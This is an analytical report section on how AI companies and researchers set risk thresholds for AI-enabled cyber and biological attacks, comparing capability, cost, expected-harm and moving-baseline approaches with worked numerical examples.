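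Investigators of a break-in usually have to infer from the attacker's behavior whether they used AI. Today's AI frameworks are easy to spot because they try so many things so quickly. An expert group that used AI only to solve one difficult problem in advance, then proceeded slowly by hand, might look the same as it did before. The record is therefore likely to overstate the proportion of AI-assisted attacks that are broad and familiar, and to miss some cases in which AI raised the ceiling on what the most capable attackers could do. Investigators could also mistake ordinary scripts for AI, since scripts can work very fast too.

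AI also makes it harder to tell whether more people are attacking or the same people are attacking more often. Analysts traditionally recognised a group by its malware, but some now see hackers produce custom software for each victim. Risk models that estimate the number of attackers and the frequency of their attacks separately may therefore become harder to check against real data.

Even a perfect count of attacks would not measure the harm. In the UK's figures for 2025, the number of nationally significant attacks doubled while calls to the NCSC for support stayed level, so the total alone would not have shown the change, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks*. The number of attacks can also rise without much more harm, if automated attacks multiply but defenders block nearly all of them. The NCSC thinks good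 security practice would have prevented almost everything it saw in the autumn of 2026, so the harm from the next wave will depend heavily on how many organisations adopt it.

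## Which kind of uplift should set the threshold

Most AI-assisted attacks on record used familiar methods that AI made faster and cheaper. A threshold based on new abilities would have missed nearly all of them. Whether that is a fault depends on what the threshold is meant to prevent. Some companies and researchers mainly want to prevent the worst single events, others want to limit the growth of all attacks, and still others want to compare both on a single scale of expected harm. Most companies combine these aims in one framework.

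### Thresholds on new ability

Meta sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) says a model reaches Meta's critical level only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. The Frontier Model Forum similarly considers safety frameworks especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

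Nobody can undo a catastrophe, so a company has good reason to find out before release whether its model makes one possible. Testing for new ability is also fairly simple, since one genuine success is enough to show it and nobody has to predict how many criminals will use the model. And a threshold on new ability doesn't restrict most ordinary work. A model that helps programmers find mistakes in their code also helps attackers find them, but it stays below the threshold until it lets attackers do something they could not do before.

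The main objection is that common attacks can multiply without crossing such a threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, published by a research centre at UC Berkeley in January 2026, criticises companies for focusing too much on novel threats. It describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand up to $500,000 for it. Gangs had extorted companies in this way for years, so the case would not have crossed a threshold that required a new kind of attack. Neither would the rise in attacks in autumn 2026, when British officials saw "no new capability" for the typical attacker.

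Supporters can reply that police and security teams already deal with ordinary crime, so safety frameworks should focus on disasters. The officials' view that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the autumn's attacks supports this. But this argument works only while defenders keep up, and a threshold based on new ability gives no warning when they start to fall behind.

Such a threshold also becomes uninformative once a model has crossed it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both at Critical, OpenAI's highest level for cyber, so OpenAI would have no higher level to assign to a successor that did the same work far more cheaply.

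### Thresholds on cost and scale

Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, has the clearest cost threshold. One condition in its 2024 policy classifies a model as critical if it makes finding zero-day flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert. Meta also considers cost, despite its "uniquely enable" test. Its scenarios describe automated attacks that cost significantly less than the same services on the black market, or that take little time.

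These thresholds fit the way most cyber harm occurs. Booters became a problem because they were cheap and easy to use, and hardly any of their customers did anything technically new. A cost threshold can also give an earlier warning, because evaluators can measure a large saving on one expensive stage of an attack before any model can carry out the whole attack. This is one reason to test bottleneck tasks, as Aguirre and colleagues recommend.

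Costs tend to fall gradually, however, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary. If each halving of an attack's cost multiplies the number of targets within reach by 2.8, a ninefold reduction multiplies it by 27 and a tenfold reduction by 32. Only the tenfold reduction would meet Magic's condition, yet the two situations are about equally dangerous.

Any limit on a continuous quantity is somewhat arbitrary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An aircraft with a chance of 1.1 in a billion is hardly more dangerous, but regulators and manufacturers still benefit from agreeing on a number in advance. The arbitrariness matters more if a company treats everything just below the limit as safe,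 which is one of the Berkeley report's criticisms of yes-or-no thresholds.

Harm also depends on defences, which can improve enough to offset cheaper attempts. A model could then cross a threshold based on cost per attempt even though harm had not increased. Evaluators could avoid this by measuring the cost per success against current defences, but most of their tests include no live defenders.

Another objection to a threshold based on cost-lowering uplift is that nearly every useful coding model would cross it. A model that doubles the speed of honest programmers will probably save attackers time too. In 2023, OpenAI's draft framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on important cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped the measure without a known explanation. The chatbots of 2025 may already have been near that line for some users. In Aguirre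 and colleagues' trial, novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, though the result was not statistically significant.

A company can limit this problem in two ways. It can measure savings only on tasks that require expertise attackers find scarce and expensive, which excludes ordinary programming. It can also respond to modest savings with modest safeguards, such as monitoring, and restrict access only when the savings are larger. Neither method fully separates attackers from defenders, because finding flaws is valuable to both.

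### Thresholds on expected harm

A risk threshold limits the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a limit on how many percentage points the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage may rise. Suppose the damage is $1 billion and the limit is one percentage point. A model that raises the annual chance of such damage from 2% to 2.5% is acceptable, but one that raises it to 4% is not.

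Unlike a limit on average harm, this limit would distinguish a disaster from many petty frauds that do the same total damage, as long as it applied to the damage from a single attack. A company could set several such limits, allowing a smaller increase for more severe damage.

Risk thresholds are also easier to justify than capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability threshold mainly measures whether harm is possible and often neglects outside factors, such as who the attackers are. This makes safeguards hard to calibrate, because no one has connected them to a particular amount of harm. A risk threshold makes that connection explicit and can count both kinds of uplift.

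An obvious objection is that the estimates are too uncertain to serve as binding limits. Human and simulated experts in the SaferAI study could differ by more than a factor of ten on the increase in total risk, so a company could choose the estimate that suited it. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warns against copying the precise probabilities used in aviation and nuclear power. Those industries have long operating records, while AI companies release new models every few months. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers risk thresholds more direct but hard to apply reliably, and notes that capability thresholds have become the most common type for cyber risks.

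Koessler and colleagues accept much of this objection. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. For example:

1. A company decides that its model may add at most one percentage point to the annual chance of a $1 billion cyberattack.
2. Analysts estimate that this would happen once a model could complete a certain type of intrusion for $1,000 per success. Because they are unsure, they recommend a capability threshold of $5,000.
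3. Evaluators test each new model. If an intrusion costs less than $5,000 per success, the stronger safeguards apply.

The threshold depends on an uncertain estimate, but nobody has to produce a new estimate in the weeks before a release. Outsiders can also examine the reasoning before anyone knows which model it will constrain. However, the capability threshold can become outdated. If defences improve or criminals change their methods, $5,000 may no longer correspond to one percentage point, in which case the analysts have to repeat their work.

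Companies could still choose optimistic estimates when setting the capability threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which collected experts' views, warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a risk threshold. It adds that capability thresholds are also hard to set and assess because current evaluations are limited, so abandoning risk estimates would not remove the problem. Most of the experts agreed that companies should publicly disclose when they exceed a threshold.

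Uncertainty also matters less when the estimate is far from the limit. Anterola and colleagues' estimate for public access to an advanced model is far above their $1 billion reference, even with their lowest figure for existing cybercrime. Their central estimate for vetted users is $0.32 billion, but it would pass $1 billion if vetted access led to just over three times as much harm as they assume.

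Estimates like these may therefore be good enough to argue against unrestricted release but too weak to show that a particular safeguard is adequate. Companies that want to release a capable model need to know whether the safeguard is adequate.

### The moving baseline

All three types of threshold can depend on what a new model is compared with. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 without AI, and a threshold applies when a model makes it ten times cheaper. Three companies then release five models:

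| Model | Cost of the attack | Reduction from best earlier option | Reduction from cost without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's first | $50,000 | 2 times | 2 times |
| Company B's first | $25,000 | 2 times | 4 times |
| Company A's second | $12,500 | 2 times | 8 times |
| Company B's second | $6,250 | 2 times | 16 times |
| Company C's first | $6,250 | None | 16 times |

If each company compares its model with the best one already available, no model reaches the threshold, even though the attack has become 16 times cheaper. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome, in which each model looks safe by itself while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

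If the companies compare their models with the world before AI, Company B's second model and Company C's model both reach the threshold. But B's model only halved attackers' existing costs, and C's didn't change them. If C cancelled its release, attackers could still use B's model and pay $6,250. A fixed pre-AI baseline therefore shows how dangerous the situation has become but exaggerates how much any one company could prevent.

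By October 2025, at least six companies had referred to competitors' models in their frameworks, explicitly or implicitly, according to Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's framework permits it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly, and it must keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make a race to the bottom less likely, but standards can still fall a long way if each company keeps its safeguards only slightly stronger than the weakest competitor's.

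Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. Meta's wording has a similar effect. If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would be uniquely enabling, because an attacker could use the other one. Meta's comparison with black-market prices can also shift, since AI may lower those prices, and later models would then have to be even cheaper to reach the threshold.

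European railways and other transport systems already follow a rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk should not rise, whereas a new AI model usually becomes available alongside the existing ones.

Company C also needs more than an equally capable rival to support its claim that it adds no risk. For misuse, Williams and colleagues say the claim depends on attackers knowing about the other model, being able to switch to it easily, and gaining nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. RAND observed one model building on another's progress against the same target, which supports their doubt about the third. Company C would also need to know how capable B's model is and how well its safeguards work, and B may have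 kept much of this private.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that companies state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Publishing both comparisons would help. The comparison with a fixed baseline seems better for deciding when safeguards should apply, because it counts the combined effect of a series of small improvements. The comparison with existing models is more useful for judging what a delay or restriction would achieve. Under this approach, Company C would sometimes have to pay for safeguards that bring little immediate benefit, but if every company waited for the others, an attacker would always have an unprotected model to use.

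### Combined and graduated thresholds

A company can set more than one threshold. Microsoft has four levels for cyber, the lowest of which covers help that hardly matters. At the medium level, a model partly automates tasks that help a low-skilled person with phishing and similar attacks. At the high level, it gives people with low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. One way to reach the critical level is to enable well-resourced experts to carry out novel and effective strategies against hardened targets.

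The lower levels cover easier versions of familiar attacks, while the highest level includes new abilities. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such tiers can trigger safeguards well before the risk becomes intolerable. They also make an arbitrary cut-off matter less, since crossing it changes the safeguards less. But two companies could still disagree about vague terms such as "meaningful" help.

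Anterola and colleagues' minimum levels for cyber capability start with the first completion of a 32-step range and rise to intrusions against hardened targets. They would measure finding flaws separately from exploiting them, because the two abilities can improve at different speeds. In an analysis they cite, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, but its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. A combined score could hide that difference.

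They use expected harm to judge how widely a company could make such a model available. The minimum levels would not decide releases by themselves, and nobody can yet enforce them. California's law, for example, penalises a company for breaking its own framework but not for failing to meet a standard it shares with its competitors.

Most of these levels depend on a model's ability, so they reflect falling costs only indirectly. The Berkeley report goes further in combining different kinds of evidence. It would divide each threshold into parts, such as the attacker's skill or the degree of automation, and connect them in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence others, with tables giving the probability of each outcome under every combination of those influences. When new evidence arrives, analysts change one probability and recalculate the others.

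A very small, invented network shows how this works. Suppose the annual chance of intolerable damage depends only on the cost of an attack and the quality of defences:

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap attack | 40% | 10% |
| Expensive attack | 10% | 2% |

Before testing a model, analysts think there is a 20% chance that it makes the attack cheap and a 50% chance that defences are weak. Weighting the four cells by these probabilities gives a 10% chance of intolerable damage. Test results then raise the estimated chance of a cheap attack to 80%, which raises the chance of intolerable damage to 21%. If defenders later improve, so that the chance of weak defences falls to 20%, the chance of intolerable damage drops to 14%. With a limit of 20%, the model would cross the threshold after the tests and fall back below it once defences improved.

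The network therefore deals with the objection that cost thresholds ignore defenders, and it shows which assumption has the largest effect. It can also include new abilities as separate variables. The report cites the SaferAI team's cyber models as an early demonstration of the method.

But someone still has to supply the 40% and the other figures. The report acknowledges that data on AI-assisted attacks are often missing, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to attract customers. There is also no record of intolerable outcomes to validate the whole network against. A network with dozens of variables could look much more precise than the guesses it contains.

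The report proposes no single limit. It describes the point at which risk becomes intolerable as a question for society that statistics cannot answer. Most people exposed to cyberattacks did not choose the risk and have little influence over the companies that create it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits, and leaving the decision to regulators would also prevent each company from choosing its own limit.

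### Whether cyber and biology need different thresholds

Cyber attackers can usually retry and have many possible victims, so a lower cost per successful attack can lead fairly directly to more attacks. Researchers can also compare a threshold with recorded attacks and adjust it. If a company sets its cost threshold somewhat too high, the first sign may be a rise in fraud or ransomware, which is harmful but leaves time to correct the mistake.

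These conditions favour basing cyber thresholds mainly on cost and scale, and using risk estimates to choose the numbers. A threshold on new ability is still necessary for attacks like NotPetya, because a single one can cause billions of dollars of damage. This threshold should take effect even if the model succeeds rarely and at great expense, because a government could afford many attempts.

A percentage change in the number of biological attacks means little when the starting number is close to zero. The number of people who could carry out an attack matters more. Suppose each capable person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The annual chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% with 100 such people and 63% with 10,000. A threshold based on whether novices gain a new ability tracks the number of capable people more closely than one based on how much time or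 money existing experts save.

A biological threshold also needs a wider margin for error, since the first clear evidence that a company set it too high could be a catastrophe. But tests in biology mostly measure knowledge, and the Frontier Model Forum cautions that information alone may not be enough to overcome the practical requirements of making a biological threat. It would therefore use the common threshold on help for novices mainly to prompt further assessment or safeguards. This is a reasonable use of weak evidence, because a missed warning could do far more harm than the extra testing and restrictions that follow a false alarm.

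Thresholds designed around the worst biological events can miss smaller but serious ones. Anterola and colleagues note that the companies' thresholds concern mass casualties, whereas the California law starts at more than 50 deaths from one incident. A model might help with an attack that the law treats as catastrophic but that is too small to meet a company's threshold.

A biological framework must also account for cost. If cheaper specialist work allowed ten expert teams to attempt a dangerous project that only one could afford before, the risk might rise about tenfold, but OpenAI's High and Critical levels might not reflect the increase.
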